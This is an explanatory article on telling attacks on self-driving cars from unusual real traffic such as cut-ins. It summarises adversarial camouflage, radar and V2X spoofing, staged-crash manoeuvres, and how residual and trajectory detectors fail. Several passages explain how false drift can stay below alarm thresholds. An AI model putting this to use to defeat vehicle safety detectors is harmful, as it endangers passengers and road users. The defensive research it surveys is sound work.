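# Telling attacks from unusual traffic in autonomous driving

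## What is an attack on a self-driving car, and what is an unusual traffic event?

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes based on what its sensors measure. Software turns the measurements into a list of nearby objects, forecasts where each one is heading and picks a path among them. An attack is a deliberate act meant to make the car perceive or do something wrong or unsafe, such as braking hard for a vehicle that is not there. An unusual traffic event is a real situation that is rare or hard to predict and that nobody staged to mislead the car, such as a motorist swerving across two lanes to reach an exit. Both can make the car brake hard, and the data leading up to the braking may look much the same.

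Research on attacks of this kind picked up around 2017. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues searched the literature from 2017 to January 2024 and found 9,748 papers. After filtering by venue, title and content, they kept 21, all of which traced an attack on a vehicle's machine-learning software to a failure of the whole vehicle, such as a collision or a needless stop.

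### From sensor to brakes

Most designs divide driving into stages, and each stage passes its result to the next. The order below follows the architecture in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), with the perception stage split into its parts.

1. Sensing passes on raw measurements: images from cameras, a three-dimensional cloud of points from lidar (a scanner that times reflected laser pulses), and distance, speed and direction from radar.
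2. Object detection passes on a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". Engineers usually draw each object as a box.
3. Tracking matches the boxes from one moment to the next and passes on a history for each object, including its speed and direction.
4. Prediction extends each history a few seconds forward and passes on an expected path.
5. Planning passes on a path for the car itself, as a series of points with a time and a speed for each.
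6. Control turns that path into commands to the throttle, steering and brakes.

The planning software works only from detected objects and their expected paths. If object detection reports a lorry where there is none, the planner treats it like any other lorry. Some newer designs remove these separate stages. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes "end-to-end" systems, in which one model maps raw sensor data directly to driving actions. These systems scale better, but engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect when something goes wrong.

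An error in an early stage of a self-driving car's software does not always change how the car drives. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues therefore separate a model-level attack, which makes one piece of software produce a wrong output, from a system-level attack, which makes the vehicle misbehave. They cite work showing that many model-level attacks designed to hide objects from the car had no effect on its driving, largely because their designers had ignored physical properties such as braking limits and where the sensors are mounted.

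### A vehicle drifts into the lane

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway, and a van slightly ahead in the next lane is travelling at 25. The car's tracking software estimates the van's sideways distance every half second, giving 3.6 metres, then 3.0, then 2.4. At that rate, the van would be directly in front of the car two seconds after the last estimate. The gap at that last estimate is 20 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed) is 4 seconds. The car can brake, move over or carry on.

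The setting is realistic. CBS News reported in *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying passengers on freeways in four US cities in November 2025. Waymo later suspended the service temporarily after trouble in a construction zone.

At least six different things could explain those three measurements. The simplest is that the van is changing lanes. A vehicle moving into the gap directly ahead of the car is called a cut-in, and whether it counts as unusual depends on the definition. Gupta and Passerone class lane changes as "normal and spontaneous situations". *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts overtaking and lane changes as rare because they are not among the most common manoeuvres, which together make up 80% of nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings. Xu and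 colleagues at Waymo made cut-ins one of 11 categories in a search for difficult scenes. They ran an automatic filter over about 6.4 million miles of driving, had people review the results, and ended with roughly 0.03% of the total.

Or the van's driver may want the car to brake. Insurance fraudsters have long used this manoeuvre against human drivers. The American motoring organisation AAA describes the "swoop and squat", in which a car cuts in without warning and then stops so that the victim runs into it. *Staged Auto Accident Fraud*, a guide from the insurers' anti-fraud body NICB, adds that on freeways another car boxes the victim in to prevent a lane change. This is a hostile manoeuvre, meaning real driving that the car perceives correctly but that someone has chosen in order to provoke an unsafe or unwanted reaction. It may not take extraordinary driving. *Generating and Characterizing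 Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) capped the attacking vehicles' acceleration and steering in simulation and still produced 208 accidents in 630 runs. However, the victim in those runs followed a simple car-following formula, so the figure is weak evidence about current robotaxis.

The third possibility is a fault. A van holding its lane may appear to drift because a sensor has slipped out of alignment or the software has misjudged a shadow or a reflection. Similar errors happen in test fleets. Test drivers at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist, according to injury records summarised in BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

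The remaining three causes all involve someone manipulating what the car perceives. The van may carry an adversarial object, a physical item such as a patch or paint pattern that is designed to make perception software err. *ControlLoc* (2024) studied patches that make the car register an object in its own path, which it calls a "move-in" attack. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) produced a similar drift with camouflage. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a similar attack on lidar used ordinary objects around a parked car to distort its box from moment to moment. The aim was to make the prediction software forecast that the parked car would drive into the victim's path.

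An attacker can also leave the van alone and feed false signals to a sensor, which is called spoofing. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a radar attack that could add a false object, or remove or shift a real one, without advance knowledge of the radar's settings. Shifting the van's position would make it appear to drift. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, note that radar measures the direction a signal comes from, so spoofing from another lane is generally detectable. They also distinguish spoofing from jamming, which drowns a sensor in noise. The car can warn that a jammed sensor is receiving no usable information, but a spoofed sensor sets off no warning because it keeps delivering plausible data. An intruder inside the car's own software could bypass the sensors. One of the attacks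 that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise uses malware to alter the detection and tracking results, so that a car in another lane seems to move in.

Last, the report of the drift may have arrived by radio. Some vehicles use radio messages, called V2X messages, to exchange information such as position and speed with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Li and colleagues list three ways to abuse these messages: falsifying their content, delaying or replaying genuine ones, and having several senders collude. In the numerical experiments they review, such attacks caused abrupt braking and acceleration, and rear-end collisions.

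### Is the reading true, and is its cause deliberate?

Discussions of "detecting attacks" tend to conflate whether the car's reading is true with whether its cause is deliberate. Here, the reading is what the tracking stage passes on: which objects exist, where they are and how they are moving. It is true if it matches the road. Its cause is deliberate if somebody intends the car to go wrong, and innocent otherwise. These two questions sort the six causes into four groups.

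| | Innocent cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| **True reading** | A real cut-in | A driver cutting in to force the car to brake |
| **False reading** | A sensor fault or software error | An adversarial object, spoofed signals or a false radio message |

An attack detector, meaning software that judges whether the car's inputs show manipulation, mostly relies on the difference between the rows, looking for signs that the reading does not match the road. A hostile manoeuvre produces no such mismatch. The van really is moving over, and the camera and radar both report it correctly, so even a perfect test of sensor integrity would pass every measurement. The manoeuvre is an attack because of the driver's purpose, which no sensor on the car measures.

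Purpose is also hard to infer from motion. On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo on Interstate 280 near San Francisco tried to pass a line of police cars that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. One cruiser swerved into the gap the Waymo was heading for, as Potter reported in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The officer cut the car off to keep it out of danger, so the case belongs with the innocent causes, even though a fraudster might have swerved along the same path.

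An attacker can exploit a car's accurate sensor readings by placing objects as well as by driving. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) tested the planning software of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, with real road objects placed by an attacker. The objects exist, so a reading that includes them is accurate. An accurate reading can also lead to a wrong forecast. In a generated video from *Challenger* (2025), a vehicle cut in suddenly from the left, and the driving model UniAD did not adjust its path because it predicted that the vehicle would stay in its lane. An integrity check would not have prevented this error, which the paper attributes to the rarity of such manoeuvres in the training data.

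A fault poses the opposite problem. The reading is false, and a good detector may well catch it, but there is no attacker. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, rather than as attacks. They make a similar point about models that become less accurate as the world drifts away from their training data. Nobody has tampered with the model, but the effects can resemble tampering. So correctly detecting a false reading does not show that anyone caused it. The cause may hardly matter for the next two seconds of driving, since the van is in its own lane either way. It matters a good deal afterwards, because a workshop can fix a misaligned sensor, but an attacker may try again at the next junction.

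Deliberate false readings differ in where the error first appears, which determines where a detector has to check for it. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on driving software, separates attacks that change the physical surroundings from those that inject wrong measurements into a sensor. When the van carries a patch, the camera records the patch accurately and the error first appears at object detection, so a test of the camera alone finds nothing wrong. When someone spoofs the radar, the measurements themselves are wrong, but they can still be plausible. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) simulated a vehicle ahead that seemed to brake at 10 metres per second squared, closing a 60-metre gap in about three and a half seconds. The false distance and speed were consistent with each other and with the laws of physics, and the paper calls the result "indistinct from a real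 scenario" from the victim's side.

### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

A false alarm is a genuine input that the detector flags as an attack. A missed attack is a manipulated input that the detector accepts as genuine. Under these definitions, a detector that does not flag a hostile manoeuvre has not missed an attack, because the input was genuine, even though the manoeuvre may endanger the passengers.

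The danger of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Suppose the van really is cutting in and the detector flags the drift as fake. If the car then disregards the van and holds its speed, it may hit the van within seconds. If the car instead stops at every alarm, it brakes hard on a motorway with traffic behind. *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (2024) names collisions with following vehicles as one danger of emergency braking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) that two Zoox test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in 2024, and Zoox recalled 258 vehicles the following year. The risk of being hit from behind also affects the car's own decisions. In March 2026 a Waymo in Texas stopped beyond the barrier arm of a railway crossing,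 though short of the tracks. According to the company's account in BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing*, stopping before the arm would have required braking so sharply that another vehicle might have hit it.

If the car misses the attack in the running example, it makes an emergency stop for a van that never left its lane, with the same danger of being hit from behind. But *ControlLoc* also describes the opposite deception, a "move-out" attack, in which a real obstacle in the car's path appears to be at the roadside and the car drives into it.

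Whether it is worse to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a doubtful reading therefore depends on what the reading shows. If it shows an extra vehicle in the lane, wrongly accepting it causes a hard stop, while wrongly rejecting it may cause a crash. If it shows a clear road, the crash risk comes from wrongly accepting it, and wrongly rejecting it usually causes some unnecessary braking.

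## Why does a real cut-in or overtaking look like an attack?

How often a detector raises a false alarm or misses an attack depends on the threshold its designers set between acceptable and suspicious readings. Designers often apply this threshold to the residual, the difference between what the car measured and what its model predicted. A spoofed sensor can produce a large residual, but so can a real lane change by another driver if the model predicted that the driver would stay in lane.

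### From prediction to alarm

A residual detector goes through the same steps every time new sensor data arrive.

1. A motion model takes the latest estimate of a vehicle's position and speed and predicts the next measurement.
2. The sensor delivers the actual measurement.
3. The detector subtracts the prediction from the measurement, which gives the residual.
4. It divides the residual by the expected error, an allowance for sensor noise and small flaws in the model, and squares the result.
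5. It compares this scaled square with a threshold and raises an alarm if the square is larger.

For a single quantity, such as a van's sideways position, the scaled square is

$$d^2 = \frac{(z-\hat z)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is the measurement, $\hat z$ the prediction and $\sigma$ the expected error. Detectors often check several quantities together. Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, give the general form, $d^2 = \nu^{\top} S^{-1} \nu$, in which $\nu$ is the list of residuals and $S$ is a matrix that holds their expected variances and the links between them.

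If the residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the spread the designers assumed, a genuine measurement of one quantity exceeds the threshold of 6.63 only once in a hundred readings. For two quantities, the threshold is 9.21.

This calculation measures how badly the prediction failed and includes nothing about attackers. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that detectors based on normal behaviour find previously unseen attacks better than other methods do, but that an accurate model of normal behaviour is hard to build, and errors in the model can cause many false alarms or many missed attacks.

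Even ordinary braking can bias the residuals. In the system that Wang and colleagues studied, a car reacts to the vehicle ahead after a short delay, and the filter treats acceleration and braking during that delay as cancelling out. They don't cancel out when the car brakes steadily, so the residuals cluster to one side of zero. A threshold centred on zero is then too strict in one direction and too lax in the other.

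### A lane change that sets off the alarm

Suppose a van moves 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane over 5 seconds, along a smooth path shaped like half a cosine wave. Its sideways position after $t$ seconds is

$$y(t) = \frac{3.5}{2}\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{5}\right)$$

In the middle second, from $t=2$ to $t=3$, the van moves 1.08 metres sideways, slightly slower than the van drifts in the motorway example above. Suppose the detector uses a lane-keeping model, which predicts no sideways movement, with an expected error of 0.3 metres over one second. The scaled square is $1.08^2/0.3^2$, or about 13. That is nearly twice the threshold, so the detector raises an alarm even though the manoeuvre is real.

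The obvious remedy is to allow for more error. Raising the expected error to 0.42 metres lowers the scaled square in the middle second to 6.6, just below the threshold.

| Second of the manoeuvre | Sideways movement | Scaled square, expected error 0.3 m | Scaled square, expected error 0.42 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 m | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 m | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.08 m | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 m | 8.5 | 4.3 |
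| 5 | 0.33 m | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Three of the five seconds raise an alarm with the tighter setting, and none do with the looser one. But because the detector uses only the numbers, the looser setting also lets through a false shift of 1.08 metres in one second. With an expected error of 0.3 metres, any false shift above 0.77 metres would have raised an alarm.

A better motion model avoids some of this trade-off. If the model carries forward the van's current sideways speed, the scaled square at these one-second updates never rises above about 1.2, even with the tighter setting, because a smooth path changes little from one second to the next. But a false drift along the same path gets the same low scores. The model also helps less over the longer periods that a planner needs. When the lane change begins, the van's sideways speed is still zero, so the model predicts no sideways movement over the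 next three seconds, but the van moves 2.3 metres.

Real cut-ins are less regular than a cosine curve. The highD drone recordings, made over six German motorway sites in 2017 and 2018, contain about 12,000 lane changes. In 3,787 of them, one identifiable vehicle was following in the target lane and both vehicles were moving. Of these, 458 count as cut-ins if the gap to the follower must be at most 10 metres when the sideways movement begins, and 1,395 count if the limit is 30 metres.

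Under the 30-metre limit, the speed changes of the vehicle cutting in added up to an average of 1.02 metres per second over the five seconds around the start of its sideways movement. The average for other lane changes was 0.79. The standard deviations were 0.50 and 0.59, so the groups overlap heavily even though their averages clearly differ.

The variation is more striking just after a vehicle crosses the lane marking. Under the 10-metre limit, vehicles cutting in spent an average of 33% of the next two seconds accelerating, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if most vehicles accelerated either nearly the whole time or hardly at all, so a model that predicted the average would be accurate for very few of them.

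### Several possible futures

The driver of a van drifting towards the lane marking may be correcting a wobble and keeping his lane. He may be cutting in, or starting to overtake a lorry ahead of him. He may also begin to move over and then abort. Each of these hidden intentions leads to its own range of future positions, so a sensible forecast is a mixture:

$$p(y) = \sum_k \pi_k \, p(y \mid k)$$

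Here $k$ runs over the possible intentions, $\pi_k$ is the probability of each, and $p(y \mid k)$ describes where the vehicle would be if its driver had that intention.

Reducing this mixture to a single prediction can let through movements that neither intention would produce. Suppose there is an illustrative 80% chance that the van keeps its lane and a 20% chance that it is in the middle second of the cut-in above, with an expected error of 0.3 metres in either case. The average prediction is then a sideways movement of 0.22 metres, which fits neither intention, and the combined expected error is 0.53 metres. A real cut-in scores 2.7 and passes, but a jump of 1.08 metres in the opposite direction also passes, with a score of 6.1.

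The detector does better if it tests each intention separately and accepts a reading that fits at least one of them. The cut-in then matches the cutting-in forecast exactly. The jump the wrong way scores 13 against lane keeping and 52 against cutting in, so it raises an alarm. This is the advantage of forecasting several futures over loosening the threshold. However, the detector still can't catch a false drift that follows the path of a plausible cut-in, and every intention the designers add widens the set of paths a false reading can follow without raising an alarm.

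Drivers also react to each other, so the probabilities keep changing and depend partly on what the self-driving car does next. If it slows down, it opens a gap and makes the cut-in more likely. If it holds its speed, the van's driver may give up halfway and steer back. The car then has a record of a vehicle that moved a metre towards its path and retreated, much like the record a brief spoofing attack would leave.

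Some situations are hard to predict even though every measurement is ordinary. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking all at once. They distinguish anomalies, which are data that deviate strongly from what is expected, from "edge cases", which are rare or novel situations that need specific design attention. Edge cases can consist of normal data in a rare combination. An odd object far from the road is an anomaly but poses no difficulty for the car, so unusual measurements are a poor guide to difficult situations.

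Gupta and Passerone use the term "atomic road events" for sudden, self-contained incidents on the road. Their examples include jaywalking pedestrians, approaching ambulances, lane changes, drivers running red lights and vehicles swerving to avoid a collision. They argue that such events amplify the practical effect of attacks on sensor inputs, because the car has to perceive and respond at once. This is plausible, but they do not measure the effect. As an illustration, they apply simulated weather and lighting to one picture of a vehicle and run it through a general image classifier, which labelled the foggy version a trailer truck. They say this is not a security test, since the classifier was not trained for driving.

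### A new leader, and a vehicle with no history

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set gap behind the vehicle in front, its leader. Suppose the leader is a lorry 60 metres ahead when a van cuts in at 20 metres. Once the software picks the van as the new leader, the measured gap falls from 60 metres to 20 between one reading and the next. At ten readings a second, a single vehicle would have to be closing at 400 metres per second to produce that drop. A residual test on the gap would flag the reading as impossible, although both distances were correct.

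Detectors for car-following rely heavily on the leader, the vehicle ahead. Wang and colleagues designed their detector to avoid false alarms over real events, such as another vehicle braking unexpectedly. It uses a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to predict a car's position and speed from the leader's movements. When the leader brakes, the detector predicts that the car will slow down, so it doesn't flag the drop in speed as suspicious.

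They tested the idea on speed data from a real trip in Michigan, with the real vehicle as the leader and a simulated car following it. They disturbed the follower's readings in four ways: single spikes, added noise, constant offsets and gradual drifts. They scored detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random disturbed reading as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

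With no reaction delay and no information about the leader, the residual test scored 0.91 on the largest disturbances but only 0.73 on the subtlest. Adding the car-following formula raised these scores to 0.97 and 0.92. Wang and colleagues then replaced the fixed threshold with a boundary that a learning algorithm fitted to residuals from normal driving, and the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.94. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, this version's score on the subtlest disturbances fell to 0.89.

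Knowing what the vehicle ahead is doing clearly helps, but the test favoured the detector. Apart from a small random term, the simulated follower obeyed the same formula that the detector used to predict it, and real drivers are less predictable. The test also lasted only 200 seconds and had the same leader throughout, so it contained no cut-ins. During a real cut-in, a detector still using the old leader would predict steady driving while the car braked for the van. The car's correct speed reading would then look false, and the software in this design replaces any reading it flags with its own prediction.

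A more recent simulation leaves the same question open. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) falsified the gaps perceived by cars driving in a line. One manipulation made a neighbouring car appear ten times farther away than it was, another added random errors, and a third made a gap appear to shrink gradually. The deceived cars kept speeding up and slowing down to compensate. The paper calls these disturbances clear indicators that a detector trained on normal driving can pick up. However, a gap also shrinks when the car ahead really brakes or another car merges, and the car behind adjusts its speed then too. Whether the disturbances are good evidence of an attack depends on how many of these real events the training data contain.

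The software can avoid the jump in the gap by treating the van as a new object with its own prediction. But it then starts with no earlier measurements of the van, so at first it has no prediction to subtract. The same problem arises when a real vehicle emerges from behind a truck. A phantom object, which the car perceives but which is not there, can also appear with no earlier measurements. The detector must either accept the new object provisionally or wait until it has enough history to check.

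Waiting is risky at motorway speeds. In *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), each detector judges 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and gives no score for the first 15 time steps, which last 1.5 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 45 metres before the first score.

### Which manoeuvres do trajectory detectors flag?

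The R-U-MAAD benchmark tests whether software can learn normal driving and then pick out driving that does not fit. Wiederer and colleagues trained detectors on about 206,000 recorded sequences of city traffic, without labels for abnormal behaviour. They built a test set of 80 normal and 80 abnormal scenes by replaying recorded traffic in a simulator while a person drove one of the cars with a keyboard. People then watched the scenes from above and labelled each moment.

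The abnormal driving includes wrong-way driving, tailgating, obstructing a following vehicle and "aggressive shearing", a lane change too close to other traffic. Its path can resemble that of a normal lane change, and the main difference is how much room the driver leaves. Wiederer and colleagues point out that a detector is likely to confuse the two if it ignores neighbouring vehicles. The human labellers also had trouble with boundaries. They marked 438 of 7,545 time steps as neither purely normal nor purely abnormal, for instance where one turned into the other, and the evaluation left these out.

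None of the 11 detectors did well. The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as a detector goes from strict to lenient. Random guessing would score about 20%, the share of abnormal moments in the test. The best detector scored 59.65%. It compresses the movements of a car and its neighbours into a short code, reconstructs the car's path from that code, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of abnormal driving. When set to catch 95% of abnormal moments, it also flagged about 76% of normal ones, compared with 81% for a simple model that assumed constant speed and direction.

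Information about neighbouring vehicles made almost no difference overall, though it should have helped with aggressive lane changes. A similar detector that used only the path of the car in question scored 59.21%, and one that also used a map scored 57.19%. The surroundings may still be relevant, and Wiederer and colleagues suggest that detectors need new training objectives to make use of them. Aggressive lane changes make up only 126 of the 1,412 abnormal time steps, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how well detectors handle this manoeuvre. In one normal lane change illustrated in the paper, the best detector's anomaly score stayed low throughout.

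These results are from 2022, and researchers have since tried to model intentions more directly. Bastola (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers the goals that would explain a vehicle's movements. Bastola reports that the method copes better with noisy sensors and with kinds of abnormal driving that were absent from training. This could help separate a hurried lane change from erratic driving. It is less likely to reveal a staged crash, because an honest driver may want the same gap.

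Abnormal driving and attacks also don't always coincide. A drowsy driver who leaves the road is driving abnormally but not attacking anyone, and a spoofed vehicle that changes lanes gently is an attack even though its path is normal. Even a perfect score on R-U-MAAD would therefore leave most of attack detection unsolved.

### Monitoring failed predictions

Another approach monitors the self-driving car's forecasts of other vehicles and raises an alarm when they turn out wrong. But forecasts of human driving are often wrong, usually with no bad consequences. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that was forecast to stay in its lane. The error matters if that car turns into the self-driving car's lane. The forecast is just as wrong if it turns the other way, but then the road ahead is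 clearer than before.

Their monitor therefore measures the consequences of a forecasting error. The forecasting software produces a sample of possible futures, and the planner gives each a penalty score, which rises as other vehicles come closer or a collision becomes more imminent. Once the real outcome is known, the monitor ranks its score against those in the sample. It raises an alarm only if the outcome was worse than nearly all of the forecast futures.

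Farid and colleagues tested this and several other monitors on 2,568 forecasts from 260 driving scenarios. They inspected each forecast by eye and labelled 3.5% as containing an error that mattered for the car. They also ran the monitors on 3,890 forecasts from collision-free recordings of human driving. The table gives the results for four monitors. The two middle columns show each monitor at its best setting, chosen after seeing the results, and the last column uses settings fixed in advance.

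| What raises the alarm | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful errors missed | Forecasts flagged in collision-free human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual path had a low probability in the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% | 58.5% |
| The time to collision is short | 17.3% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| A collision is possible if the other driver is hostile | 23.7% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| The outcome is costlier than nearly all forecast futures | 8.4% | 7.9% | 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on the setting |

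The top row is the most relevant to lane changes. The forecasting software in this test already allowed for several possible futures, but a monitor based on its probabilities still flagged more than half of ordinary human driving. Farid and colleagues found that the monitor often flagged safe scenes that the software had forecast accurately. One likely reason is that a forecast spread over many futures gives each a low probability, including the one that happens. Forecasting several futures therefore does not prevent false alarms unless the test applied to the forecast is also good.

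Judging outcomes by their cost removed most of these alarms, but some of the remaining ones were responses to real surprises. In one scene, a nearby pedestrian who was forecast to stand still at a crossing moved quickly towards the car. An alarm is useful there because the car needs a new plan, but it isn't a sign of an attack. A real cut-in that the car failed to foresee raises the planner's cost in the same way as a fake one, so the monitor can tell whether a surprise is dangerous but not whether an attacker caused it.

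The more recent *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) examines how much error is normal at a given moment, using two forecasting models and three sets of traffic recordings. For each combination of model and recordings, the errors fell into a low group and a high group, with the high group making up between 5.9% and 42.3% of the total. On highways, forecasts were mostly in the low group, and the occasional high-error episodes corresponded to manoeuvres such as lane changes and merging.

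How surprising a lane change appears depends on the forecasting model as well as the road. On the same highway recordings, the high-error share was 5.9% with one model and 19.2% with the other. Guo and Su also found no reliable outward signs of a switch between the groups. In an example they plot, the number of road users and their speeds barely changed when the errors jumped.

A single fixed threshold suits neither group. If it is low enough for quiet motorway driving, every merge sets it off, and if it is high enough for merges, it overlooks a great deal on an empty road. Guo and Su instead estimate the current group from the latest error and adjust the threshold to it. Their detector also accumulates evidence over time, using a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

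$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the latest forecasting error, $f$ describes the errors in familiar traffic, and $g$ describes the errors in conditions unlike the training data. An error more typical of unfamiliar conditions raises the sum, an ordinary error lowers it, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches the threshold. One unusual error is rarely enough to trigger the alarm, but a lane change lasts several seconds, so its errors can add up to the threshold too.

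In their follow-up, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) estimated how likely the errors are to switch between the low and high groups from one time step to the next. The probability was 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway, 0.55 for merging from a slip road and 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians. The new detector compares pairs of successive errors with the pattern from normal driving, so routine switching does not count as evidence of a change.

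This reduced false alarms. At a setting that catches 95% of unfamiliar conditions, the new detector flagged 24% of familiar cases in the highway data, compared with 36% for the 2025 version. In the most crowded city data, it flagged 39%, compared with 51%. The detector's targets were conditions unlike the training data, whatever their cause, so these figures don't measure how well it detects attacks. Its response is also delayed, because it can measure a forecasting error only after the other vehicle has moved, and it evaluates errors in blocks. A van that really is cutting in may be well into the lane before the detector has evaluated the errors.

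## How can an attack pass for ordinary driving?

Imitating real motion helps an attacker avoid an alarm, because a false drift that follows the path of a plausible cut-in can stay below a residual threshold. It also helps the attack work, since tracking software smooths out errors that last for a single camera frame, and an object that jumps sideways and back will seldom make a car brake.

Suppose a tracker estimates a van's sideways position by combining each new measurement with a forecast, weighting the measurement 30% and the forecast 70%. One false reading that places the van a metre too far left moves the estimate by 0.3 metres. If the next three readings are correct, the error shrinks to 0.21, 0.15 and then 0.10 metres. If the false readings continue, it grows to 0.51 and then 0.66 metres, and the car is soon tracking the van in the wrong place. An attacker therefore needs a series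 of false readings that agree with each other, and such a series can look like a real manoeuvre.

### A painted vehicle that seems to drift

A changing viewing angle was a nuisance in earlier attacks on cameras, because a pattern that fools an object detector from one side may fail from another. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, from May 2026, uses the changing angle to create false motion. The pattern covers parts of a vehicle's bodywork and never changes, but an overtaking or approaching car sees it from a slightly different direction in each frame. The detector's error in locating the vehicle changes too, and the researchers optimised the pattern so that the error grows towards the victim's path. The tracker registers a steady drift, the prediction software predicts that the vehicle will cut in, and the planner brakes. The attacker needs no projector, screen or radio, and the paper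 argues that even a parked vehicle could have this effect on passing cars.

The researchers tested the idea on 220 scenes from the nuScenes driving recordings. They digitally added the pattern to one vehicle in three consecutive frames. Three camera-based object detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++, then estimated that vehicle's position, and two separate chains of tracking, prediction and planning software processed the estimates. An attack succeeded if the planner called for braking of at least 3 metres per second squared within the three frames. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would take 10 seconds to stop, so "hard braking" here includes responses well short of an emergency stop.

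| Vehicle carrying the pattern | Scenes | Tested on scenes not used to design the pattern? | Attacks that caused hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV or sedan ahead to the right, travelling the same way | 120 | Yes | 48.3% to 66.7%, depending on the software |
| Ten other combinations of vehicle type, position and direction | 100 | No | 66.7% to 87.5%, depending on the combination |

The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% comes from the second row. The attack succeeded in seven of eight scenes with a van, and the researchers had designed the pattern for those same eight scenes. The first row is the better guide to how a pattern would perform in a new place. Its average success rate was 55.3% with one software chain and 62.2% with the other.

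In these tests on new scenes, the detected box moved by an average of 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. These small errors shifted the forecast path by an average of about 3 metres.

A residual detector would struggle to catch a drift of this size. nuScenes has labels at two frames a second, so the three frames would span one second, during which the box moves a further 0.40 metres. The van in the worked lane change above moved 0.33 metres in its first second. Even if all 0.52 metres of the drift were sideways and built up within a second, its scaled square would be 3.0 at an expected error of 0.3 metres, less than half the alarm threshold of 6.63.

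How the error develops seems to matter as well as its size. The researchers also tried a version of the attack that did not aim to make the error grow steadily from frame to frame. With BEVDet, the final shift fell by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but hard braking fell more sharply, from 57.5% to 26.7% of scenes in one chain and from 65.0% to 41.7% in the other. The pattern is not entirely consistent, since another weakened version with a final shift of only 0.43 metres still caused hard braking in nearly half the scenes.

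The same false drift could also stop the victim from overtaking. In one example, the victim was about to pass a vehicle that was preparing to turn right. The vehicle's box appeared to move up to 1.16 metres towards the victim's path instead, so the planner abandoned the manoeuvre. An attacker might value this outcome because it looks like ordinary caution and leaves no crash to investigate.

There is good reason to doubt the attack would work this well on a road. Nobody painted a real vehicle, and recorded images can't show what would happen after the car brakes. The researchers also chose scenes in which the vehicle was near the victim's path and the viewing angle changed enough, so the success rates don't apply to traffic in general.

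A bigger obstacle is that the attacker needs to know the victim's object detector. The main tests assume full access to it. The paper suggests that an attacker without access could design the pattern on a substitute, but this barely worked in its tests. A pattern designed for one detector moved the final box by at most 0.13 metres on another, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 metres on its original detector. Several of the transferred patterns pushed the box slightly the wrong way. Patterns transferred better between vehicle types, with a final shift of about 0.35 metres when the researchers adapted them from an SUV to a sedan or the reverse.

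The paper also names possible defences, including combining several kinds of sensor and checking whether motion is physically consistent. It argues that these would reduce but not eliminate the vulnerability, though it does not test any of them. All three object detectors relied on cameras alone, so the results provide little evidence about cars that also measure the vehicle's position with lidar or radar.

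### Misleading a forecast by driving

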